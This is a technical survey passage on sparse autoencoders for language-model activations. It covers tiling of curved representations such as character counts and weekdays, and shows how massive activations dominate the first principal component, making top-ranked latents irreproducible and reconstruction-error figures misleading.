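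The encoder's threshold probably explains the result. A latent that fires within 15 degrees of its direction on the unit circle has a threshold of $\cos 15° = 0.97$. With the same threshold, it fires up to 61 degrees away at distance 2 from the centre, and never fires at distance 0.5. Such latents can't fire on the same arc at every distance. TopK latents might, because scaling an activation doesn't change which inner products are largest. Since the experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, the reassuring result may not hold for TopK encoders.

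The estimate of $\alpha$ is less reliable. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the frequency at which latents fire falls with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues read this as an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But they had defined the exponent as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to concept frequencies, because tiling splits one common concept into many rarer latents.

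Heavy tiling should also give many latents a nearly parallel neighbour. Few latents in Gemma Scope have one, and in the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, the neighbours in the closest pairs never fired.

### Capturing a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define a better outcome than tiling. Suppose a curve or surface $\mathcal{M}$ lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace. An SAE captures $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

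$$\left\| h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(h)\, d_i \right\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{M}$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The same few latents have to reconstruct every part of the curve.

They prove that capture is possible if $k$ latents span the subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and the cosine between any two decoder directions is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. That limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. A tiled circle far exceeds it, since neighbours among 24 evenly spaced directions have a cosine of 0.97. The theorem also assumes an ideal choice of latents, which a trained encoder only approximates. Because latents can't be negative, a circle centred on the origin needs at least three of them, one more than the dimension of its subspace.

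Tiling without capture takes two forms. In shattering, different stretches of the curve activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap heavily, but no group of $k$ latents accounts for the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues produced all of these outcomes in synthetic data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, made each data point by adding together points from a few of the shapes, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four latents active at a time. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more they were diluted.

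They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with 64 to 256 active latents. For concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature, they selected latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained kept rising even when the number of selected latents was well above the number of dimensions each shape occupies, which indicates dilution.

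Every SAE in this analysis explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, so low reconstruction error doesn't imply capture. The error depends only on the sum of the active latents, and many different combinations of latents add up to the same point. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct even a single direction with zero error, and that some of these SAEs have decoder directions nearly perpendicular to those of others. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar mismatch at very low error.

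After fitting a dictionary, an analyst can try to group the latents that tile the same curve. These latents need not point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together and which exclude each other. They fitted an Ising model, which assigns every pair of latents a positive or negative coupling after allowing for how often each fires alone. On three known concepts with three latents each, the couplings separated the groups clearly and decoder similarity did not. The test was small, and they call the grouping unreliable in practice because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

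### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most thorough example in a language model is from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

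The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and examined a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with ten million latents. Ten of these latents tracked the character count. Each one's activation rose and fell over a range of counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Usually two of the ten were active at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. The first six components explained 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so someone who used only the probe could have concluded that the count lies on a straight line. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

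Two interventions show that the model uses this subspace. Deleting it at one early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the second intervention, Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt that had reached character 42 of a line, where the next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

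They also found the attention heads that read the curve of character counts. These heads rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and they attend strongly when the line is nearly full. This wouldn't work if the counts lay on a straight line, because a linear map can only stretch or flip a line. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks, and such a curve appeared at the same time as a sudden change during training.

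The interventions act on the whole subspace, so they support the curve but don't establish that the ten latents are the network's units. Still, the latents are less arbitrary than the arcs on a circle. Dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of a line provides a fixed point. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues feared doesn't happen here. There was still some splitting, with three latents covering roughly characters 20 to 45 but responding differently to the overall line width.

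### Ringing

Activations for nearby counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the cosine similarity between their activations becomes negative, and then the activations become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and it comes from packing many points into few dimensions.

Suppose each of 150 points on a ring should be similar to its closest neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. That is easy in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps only the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves in the Fourier series. If the original similarity is very narrow, these have nearly equal weight, and the cosine between two points at angle $\Delta$ on the ring is about

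$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

It falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises back to 0.2 on the opposite side of the ring. Ringing also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which close neighbours attracted each other and all other pairs repelled.

Two counting latents with a negative cosine don't necessarily represent opposites. The ringing is a real feature of the network's representations, since it appears in the trained probes and decoder directions as well as in the average activations. But it would appear for any long sequence that a network has to keep distinguishable in a small subspace.

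### Brackets, tables and numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the same pattern in four other tasks: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in a table, and the size of a number in powers of ten. They used two Gemma 2 models and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B, but had SAEs only for the Gemma models.

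Bracket depth seemed to fit best, but the cosine similarities suggest that this was because depth 0 has a direction of its own, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. In one layer, 15 of the 20 latents that varied most with depth were selective, meaning that their peak was more than three times their average, and PC1 of the average activations held over 90% of the variance. However, one outlier and a tight cluster would give PC1 almost all the variance whether or not the cluster was in order. A probe for depth scored at least 99% on its training data but only 53–57% on new data, where chance is about 9%.

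The 90% criterion is an odd test for a curve, because a curve that bends a lot should need several components. Claude's representation of character count, for example, needs six to explain 95% of its variance.

The pattern clearly failed for numbers. Their averages needed four or five components and showed no clear order. Up to 12 of the top 20 latents were selective, but none rose or fell steadily with the number's size. Under tiling, a latent for a middle range should rise and then fall, but these responses were erratic. Indentation and table rows gave intermediate results, with latents that mostly marked boundary values such as zero indentation.

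Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves arise when a token's identity largely determines the value. This is tentative because they studied only four tasks, and Claude's character count is hard to reconcile with it because the count depends on every earlier token in the line. Bassi and Tomar also swapped the top three directions between tokens with different values. For indentation in the smaller Gemma model, this cut a probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. The directions therefore hold the information, but the experiment didn't test whether the model's output depends on them.

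*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) also found that order in a pretrained language model varies by domain. Size adjectives showed the clearest order, and each concept had its own subspace.

### The error that remains

Some of an activation is missing from any SAE reconstruction, and researchers call this remainder dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error $h - \hat h$ a linear map $B$ could predict from the activation $h$ itself. They called whatever the map missed nonlinear error:

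$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(h,\; \hat h + Bh)$$

Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. This suggests that there are whole subspaces the SAEs mostly fail to learn. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew by orders of magnitude, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. In other layers, it fell somewhat.

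A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, while one trained on the linear error left 54%. The first SAE's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. A better procedure for choosing latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues concluded that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer undiscovered linear concepts than the linear error.

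Curved representations might explain this nonlinear error. In the circle example, with eight evenly spaced latents and only the nearest one active, the error is 5% of the variance. The best linear map predicts only 5% of that error, so by this definition nearly all of it is nonlinear. But the error shrinks as $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of latents, and falls to 0.6% with 24. If larger SAEs kept tiling their curves more finely, the nonlinear error should therefore fall. For it to stay constant, either the extra latents must represent something else or the error must have another source.

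*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, agrees that curvature alone doesn't establish a permanent floor on the error. Such a floor could also come from a dense component of the activations, which no small set of directions can describe. The survey warns that papers have used "dark matter" for several different quantities, so their percentages may not be comparable.

### Coordinates or fragments

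Tiling is most misleading when the values between latents are meaningful, as they are for character counts. Nothing in the text changes at character 35 or 55, so the individual latents aren't separate concepts. They still work well as local coordinates, since two or three active latents are enough to locate any of 150 counts.

Gurnee and colleagues say the piecemeal view carries a "complexity tax", because the analyst has to track many small interactions instead of one rotation. But they had made little progress with probes and interventions until they learned from the latents what to look for. Even then, the text on which the latents fired suggested only a vague connection to line breaks. The counting became clear once they plotted the latents against known counts in synthetic text.

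The separate-concepts reading fits weekdays better than it first seemed to. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to find circles of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic. It also reported that the circles represent time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested for this continuity in Llama 3.1 8B and found seven separate states.

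Moving an activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 changed the output little near each weekday and quickly in between. Times of day shifted the activations towards neighbouring days, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

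Preprocessing also affected how separate the weekdays looked. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were so scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues then put each of the seven weekdays in turn into every context and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

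Bhalla and colleagues had found that steering from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's output smoothly, and took this as a sign that the curve matters. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes at layer 28, near the output, but abrupt ones at layer 2, so the result depends on the layer where one intervenes. Their evidence is also limited, because weekdays are discrete and low sensitivity may not reliably identify naturally occurring activations. Still, a latent for Tuesday is probably not a fragment of a larger structure, and the arc between Tuesday and Wednesday may only be a product of fitting a curve to seven points.

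In most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained, some latents fired on years with a particular final digit, and others carried information about the decade. The final digit is a separate property, so not every latent that responds to years covers a stretch of a single timeline.

Steering along a curve tiled by several latents requires lowering one latent while raising the next. Raising a single latent pushes the activation off the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues give this as one reason why steering with individual latents is often brittle.

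## The first principal component created by extreme activations

In the middle layers of many language models, nearly all the variance of the activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). This variance comes from a few token positions, usually including the first in the text, where a few dimensions have values far larger than anywhere else. These values, called massive activations, determine PC1. SAEs can tile straight lines as well as curves, so an SAE may use dozens of latents to reconstruct PC1. These latents often rank highest by how much the model depends on them, but a second SAE trained on the same data usually has a different set.

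### How one token in a hundred determines PC1

Suppose a share $p$ of the activations lies at a distance $M$ from the rest, all in the same direction. The gap between the two groups adds $p(1-p)M^2$ to the variance along that direction. If $V$ is the total variance within the groups, PC1's share of the variance is about

$$w_1 \approx \frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2 + V}$$

If one activation in a hundred is at 50 times the typical spread $\sqrt{V}$, this share is 96%, and at 100 times it is 99%. Mean-centring makes no difference, because it moves the extreme and ordinary activations by the same amount. Leaving out the extreme activations removes the component.

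Researchers noticed the effect years before they could explain it. Delisle and Tan recount in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between a model's representations of words, so two words could seem alike because of those dimensions alone. In 2024, researchers found that the extreme values can be almost independent of the input, that they attract attention to their tokens, and that individual weights in early layers can produce them.

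### Where the extreme values come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models, counting each attention layer and each MLP as a separate block. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds extreme values to some dimensions of the residual stream. Blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less in those dimensions, so the extreme values persist through most of the network.

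PC1's share of the variance rises and falls in a similar way. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Delisle and Tan measured 5% at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 93% after layer 3, 45% after layer 10 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the network, the share stayed at about 5% or less throughout, so this component results from training.

In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values come from an MLP that multiplies two linear functions of its input. Each output is therefore roughly quadratic in the input. For the dimensions with massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a single term dominates:

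$$\text{output}_k \approx g_k\,(s^\top h)^2 = g_k\, d \cos^2(s, h)$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's input, which normalisation has scaled to squared length $d$; $s$ is a unit vector; and $g_k$ is a very large gain. (The paper's last step has $\sqrt{d}$ and an unsquared cosine, which doesn't follow from the line before.) All the affected dimensions have nearly the same $s$, so they become extreme together, in nearly fixed proportions, and only at tokens whose input points along $s$.

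The first token in a text nearly always produces massive activations. It can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards $s$. When the researchers tried every item in the vocabulary as the first token, over 98% produced massive activations in each of seven models. The same items rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and newlines can also have massive activations, because in early layers several attention heads attend almost entirely to the token itself, much as they must at the first position.

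Many attention heads also direct much of their attention to these tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of what the text is about. Normalisation links attention sinks to massive activations. A few extreme values account for almost all of each token vector's length, so dividing by that length shrinks every other dimension nearly to zero. The extreme values have nearly fixed proportions, so the normalised vectors are almost identical across these tokens. They are easy to separate from ordinary vectors, and an attention head can use them as a default place to attend.

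Attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and a measure of how common sinks are was 46%. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520 but left the sink measure almost unchanged, at 45%. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each dimension separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink measure to 61%. All three models predicted text about equally well.

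Training without weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275, although the model had fewer sinks and predicted text slightly worse. A spike 3.2 times as large adds about ten times as much variance along PC1. The variance along PC1 therefore depends heavily on the architecture and training settings, and a larger variance doesn't mean that the network represents more about the text.

### Different latents in every run

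Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero in the reconstruction raised the model's loss. They then trained more SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in another SAE.

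In GPT-2, the most important latents were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. The pattern was similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models, but not in the two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant. Across all ten models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred correlated at −0.93 with PC1's share of the variance.

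The latents that failed to recur were mostly those partly aligned with PC1. Latents with a squared cosine to PC1 below 0.01 recurred at the usual rate. A latent that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run, but five of the ten SAEs had none. Each SAE also had 38 to 106 latents between these two groups, about 1% of those in use, which together reconstructed PC1. At most 2.6% of these recurred.

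The problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 46% of the top 150 latents recurred, about the same as in the whole dictionary, compared with 60% of the top 300. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated in every model. But people often study only the top of a ranking, for example to choose latents for tracing a circuit.

Much of the effect also depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan ignored the loss at the first token position but kept the same SAEs, 70% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred. When they replaced a latent's positive values with positive values it had taken elsewhere, instead of with zero, 83% recurred. In Pythia-1.4B, though, only 27.5% recurred with the same replacement, so the choice of ablation doesn't fully explain the effect.

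### Why TopK allows it

Let $v$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. Place two decoder directions at an angle $\theta$ on either side of $v$:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

If an activation is $av$, with $a$ positive, these two latents reconstruct it exactly, because their parts along $u$ cancel:

$$av = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

This works for any angle below 90 degrees and any choice of $u$. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so with 64 available, training does not penalise using two or more latents at an angle instead of a single latent along $v$. Two runs can therefore learn completely different directions and have the same error.

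An L1 penalty, by contrast, grows with the size of the coefficients. In the example, the coefficients add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when $\theta = 0$ and both latents coincide with $v$. At 80 degrees, where each latent has a squared cosine of 0.03 with PC1, the sum is 5.8 times as large.

The same example shows why these latents seem so important. Deleting one of the pair leaves nothing to cancel the other's part along $u$, which creates an error of length $\tfrac{a}{2}\tan\theta$. At 80 degrees that is 2.8 times $a$, and $a$ is already enormous. Delisle and Tan tested this by deleting only the part of each top-50 latent that lies outside PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88–100% as much damage as deleting the whole latent. In Llama-3.1-8B it did 71% as much.

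Removing 141 PC1-aligned latents from a Qwen SAE at once raised the loss by 7.7 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Removing only the parts of these latents along PC1 raised it by 6.1 nats, and removing only the other parts raised it by 0.7. Qwen depends on the signal these latents supply as a group, but the importance of each one individually mostly reflects the error left when the remaining latents no longer cancel out.

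Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective made the latents more reproducible, as predicted. In GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. But PC1 did not end up in a single latent, although the simple example suggests it should. The number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred, compared with 3% before.

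This is plausibly because real activations contain more than PC1. The L1 penalty for an activation is lowest when a latent points along the whole activation, so a latent for an ordinary concept can reduce the penalty by including a little of PC1. If so, the penalty makes these mixtures of PC1 and concepts reproducible but doesn't separate them.

Initialising one latent along PC1 reduced the median number of latents partly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2 from 65 to one, and 68% of the top 50 latents then recurred. However, the error outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5% of the variance there.

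Other sparsity rules that don't penalise the coefficients had the same problem as TopK. With a threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) or a TopK budget shared across a batch, the most important latents recurred less often than the average latent in every model where PC1 held at least 93% of the variance. With a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, 95–100% of the top 50 latents recurred in every model tested.

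### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

The usual measure of an SAE's error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. Errors along PC1 and errors outside it are perpendicular, so their squares add, and the measure splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$$

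The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. Less than 0.3% of their total error lies along it, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In GPT-2, PC1 holds 96.85% of the variance, so the factor is 1/0.0315, or about 31.7, which matches the measured ratio. The SAEs explain 99.6% of GPT-2's total variance but leave 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B the factor is about 890, and the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

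Comparing models by total FVU can therefore rank them wrongly. Qwen's total FVU is 180 times lower than Gemma-2-9B's, but Gemma's SAEs leave less of the variance outside PC1 unexplained (22% against 33%). The SAEs learn something about this remaining variance. For comparison, 64 further principal components in GPT-2 leave 54% of it unexplained, or 36% if the best 64 are chosen separately for each token.

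Even the length of the texts affects the reported score. Delisle and Tan evaluated one published SAE for Pythia-160M on texts cut to different lengths:

| Length of each text | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 88% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 tokens | 67% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 tokens | 33% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

On longer texts, the SAE's error outside PC1 fell slightly, but its total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) became five times as large. First tokens make PC1 larger, and they are a smaller share of the tokens in longer texts.

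The same goes for the main experiments, which used separate Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at 128 tokens. About 1.4% of GPT-2's activations in these experiments were extreme. If only the first token of each text had extreme activations, the formula for $w_1$ gives a PC1 share of roughly 70% for texts of 1,024 tokens, instead of 97%. A 70% share would still multiply the error by about three, but the factor of 30 applies to short texts.

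### Leaving out tokens

The simplest remedy is to drop the first position. This cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. The share only falls from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, so those models must have extreme activations at later positions too. In Gemma-2-2B, the share is still 67% after dropping the first position, but 15% after dropping all special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text.

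Dropping the first token can fail even in Llama. If the tokeniser doesn't add the opening marker, PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance afterwards. The remedy is therefore safe only if the analyst recomputes PC1's share after applying it.

Filtering by length catches extreme activations wherever they occur. Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, excludes activations of extreme length from training but doesn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen3-8B. At one early layer and one middle layer, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations and reduced PC1's share from over 99% to under 3%. Near the end of the network, the highest cutoff removed nothing, and PC1's share stayed at 75%.

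An SAE trained this way can't reconstruct the extreme activations left out of its training. For GPT-2, replacing all activations with such an SAE's reconstructions gave a loss of 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. On ordinary tokens, its error outside PC1 was 13.4%, compared with 13.6% for the standard SAE, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the error was higher, at 34% compared with 28%. Filtering may be fine for finding latents to inspect, but if the reconstruction is put back into the network, the extreme tokens have to keep their original activations.

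### Leaving out PC1

Another option is to keep every token and remove PC1 from the activations before training. Delisle and Tan subtracted each activation's projection on PC1, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the projection back to the SAE's output. For existing SAEs they also tried a cheaper method, which leaves latents with a squared cosine to PC1 of at least 0.01 out of the importance ranking. This excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of the latents in use. Both methods made the top latents much more reproducible in the models with the problem:

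| Model | PC1's share | All latents shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 after leaving out PC1-aligned latents | Top 50 after training without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
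| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

Removing more components after PC1 made little further difference. In Pythia-160M, 4% of the top 50 recurred with all components present and 86% recurred without PC1. When more components were removed, up to the first 50, between 74% and 90% recurred.

Training SAEs without PC1 also reduces the reconstruction error outside PC1, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models. At tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none for the rest of the activation. Replacing Qwen's activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 0.065 nats with the new SAE, compared with 0.115 with the standard one. The new SAEs need one extra number per token, the coordinate along PC1, but most of the gain remained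 when they used one fewer latent to offset it.

The latents at the top of the corrected rankings are also more useful for changing behaviour. In one test, Delisle and Tan picked five of the top 50 latents and copied their values from a sentence with a plural subject to one with a singular subject, or the reverse, to switch the model between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, the same result as with random latents. When they left out the PC1-aligned latents, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 65% of cases with any of the three rankings.

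Training without PC1 had a less consistent effect on written explanations of the latents. One language model described each top latent from example texts, and another used the description to predict where the latent would fire. Without PC1, the prediction score, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.55 to 0.73 for Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's PC1-aligned latents fire almost only on the marker that opens a text, which makes them easy to describe, so its higher score with PC1 probably did not indicate a better SAE.

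The change had almost no benefit for sentiment, topic and emotion classifiers that used 20 latents, whose average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. It also had no benefit in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance. The share of the top 50 that recurred there fell from 96% to 92%.

Whitening also removes PC1's dominance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same total number of coefficients, whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39%, compared with 38% for training without PC1. The total error rose to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, because whitening removes the priority given to errors along PC1, but the model's loss was nearly the same with either method. In GPT-2, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by less than 2% and slightly increased the model's loss. In Gemma-2-2B, it didn't reduce the error at all.

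### Published dictionaries and an image model

Many published SAEs avoid most of the problem through their preprocessing. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude special tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale each activation to a fixed length. For these SAEs, the error outside PC1 was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU. Measuring OpenAI's GPT-2 SAE in the original activation space raises its ratio from 1.03 to 10.9.

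The ratio was about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a later collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. For Qwen Scope it was typically 99, but that figure includes the extreme tokens that its developers left out of training. Without those tokens, the ratio fell to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. A user who applies the Qwen Scope SAEs to every token will get a very different error from one who filters out the extreme tokens as the developers did.

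Image models have the same problem. Meta's DINOv2 divides each picture into patches, and some background patches have activation vectors with extremely large norms. PC1 holds 96% of the variance, and an SAE that left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained left 34% unexplained outside PC1. Training without PC1 only reduced that 34% to 33%.

A version of DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens in which the network can store intermediate results, has no such outliers. PC1's share drops to 4%, and the total FVU rises to 43%, close to the 44% outside PC1. Registers therefore stop the reported error from being misleadingly low, but they don't make the activations easier for the SAE to reconstruct. They also didn't make the latents more reproducible, since 16% of all latents recurred across runs with registers and 29% without.

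### The instability that remains

PC1 explains why the most important latents change between runs, but not why so many others do. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that only 30% of latents recurred between two SAEs for Llama-3-8B. In Delisle and Tan's own language-model SAEs, 44–68% of all latents recurred, with or without PC1 removed. In GPT-2, removing PC1 lowered the share slightly, from 47% to 44%.

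An L1 penalty makes latents more likely to recur across runs, but a strong one also makes the SAE less accurate. For Pythia-1.4B, a mild penalty raised the share of all latents that recurred from 62.5% to 72% with no loss of accuracy. A penalty about 30 times stronger raised it to 93%, but left only eight latents active at a time and increased the error outside PC1 from 23% to 54%. A poor SAE can be highly reproducible, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents match the network's own concepts.

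Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by groups of latents largely recur between runs even when the individual latents don't. This fits the two-latent example, where every solution spans PC1 but the direction $u$ is arbitrary.

### The network needs PC1

None of this makes PC1 noise. Delisle and Tan changed the activations of running models in three ways: they set the coordinate along PC1 to its overall average, set it to its average for the same token position, or removed a random direction. The resulting losses, in nats per token, were:

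| Model | Unchanged | PC1 set to its average | PC1 set to its average for the position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

Deleting PC1 damages every model, and Qwen stops working as a language model. But GPT-2, Llama and Gemma perform as well as before if PC1 is instead replaced with its average value at each position. In these models, PC1 works much like a fixed parameter. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the near-constant vectors that normalisation produces. In Qwen and Pythia-6.9B, using this average prevents only part of the damage, perhaps because their massive activations also occur at full stops or newlines, whose positions vary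 from text to text.

PC1 has little to do with what the text is about. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion averaged 38–40% accuracy when given only PC1 and 79–86% when given the full activation. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4B, the coordinate along PC1 had a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector. PC1 therefore shows which tokens have extreme activations, and a label such as "formality" or "sentiment" would almost certainly be wrong.

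Comparing PC1 with random directions is a poor way to test such a label. In GPT-2, PC1 predicted 17% of the variance in token position, and the best random directions predicted 21%. Because 97% of the activation variance lies along PC1, a projection on a random direction mostly measures PC1 too. A fair comparison has to use random directions perpendicular to PC1, which reached only 8%.

### Dense latents as real features

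*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest case against treating dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, as training errors. SAE developers have sometimes tried to suppress these latents. Many of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so that each pair covers both directions along a single line.

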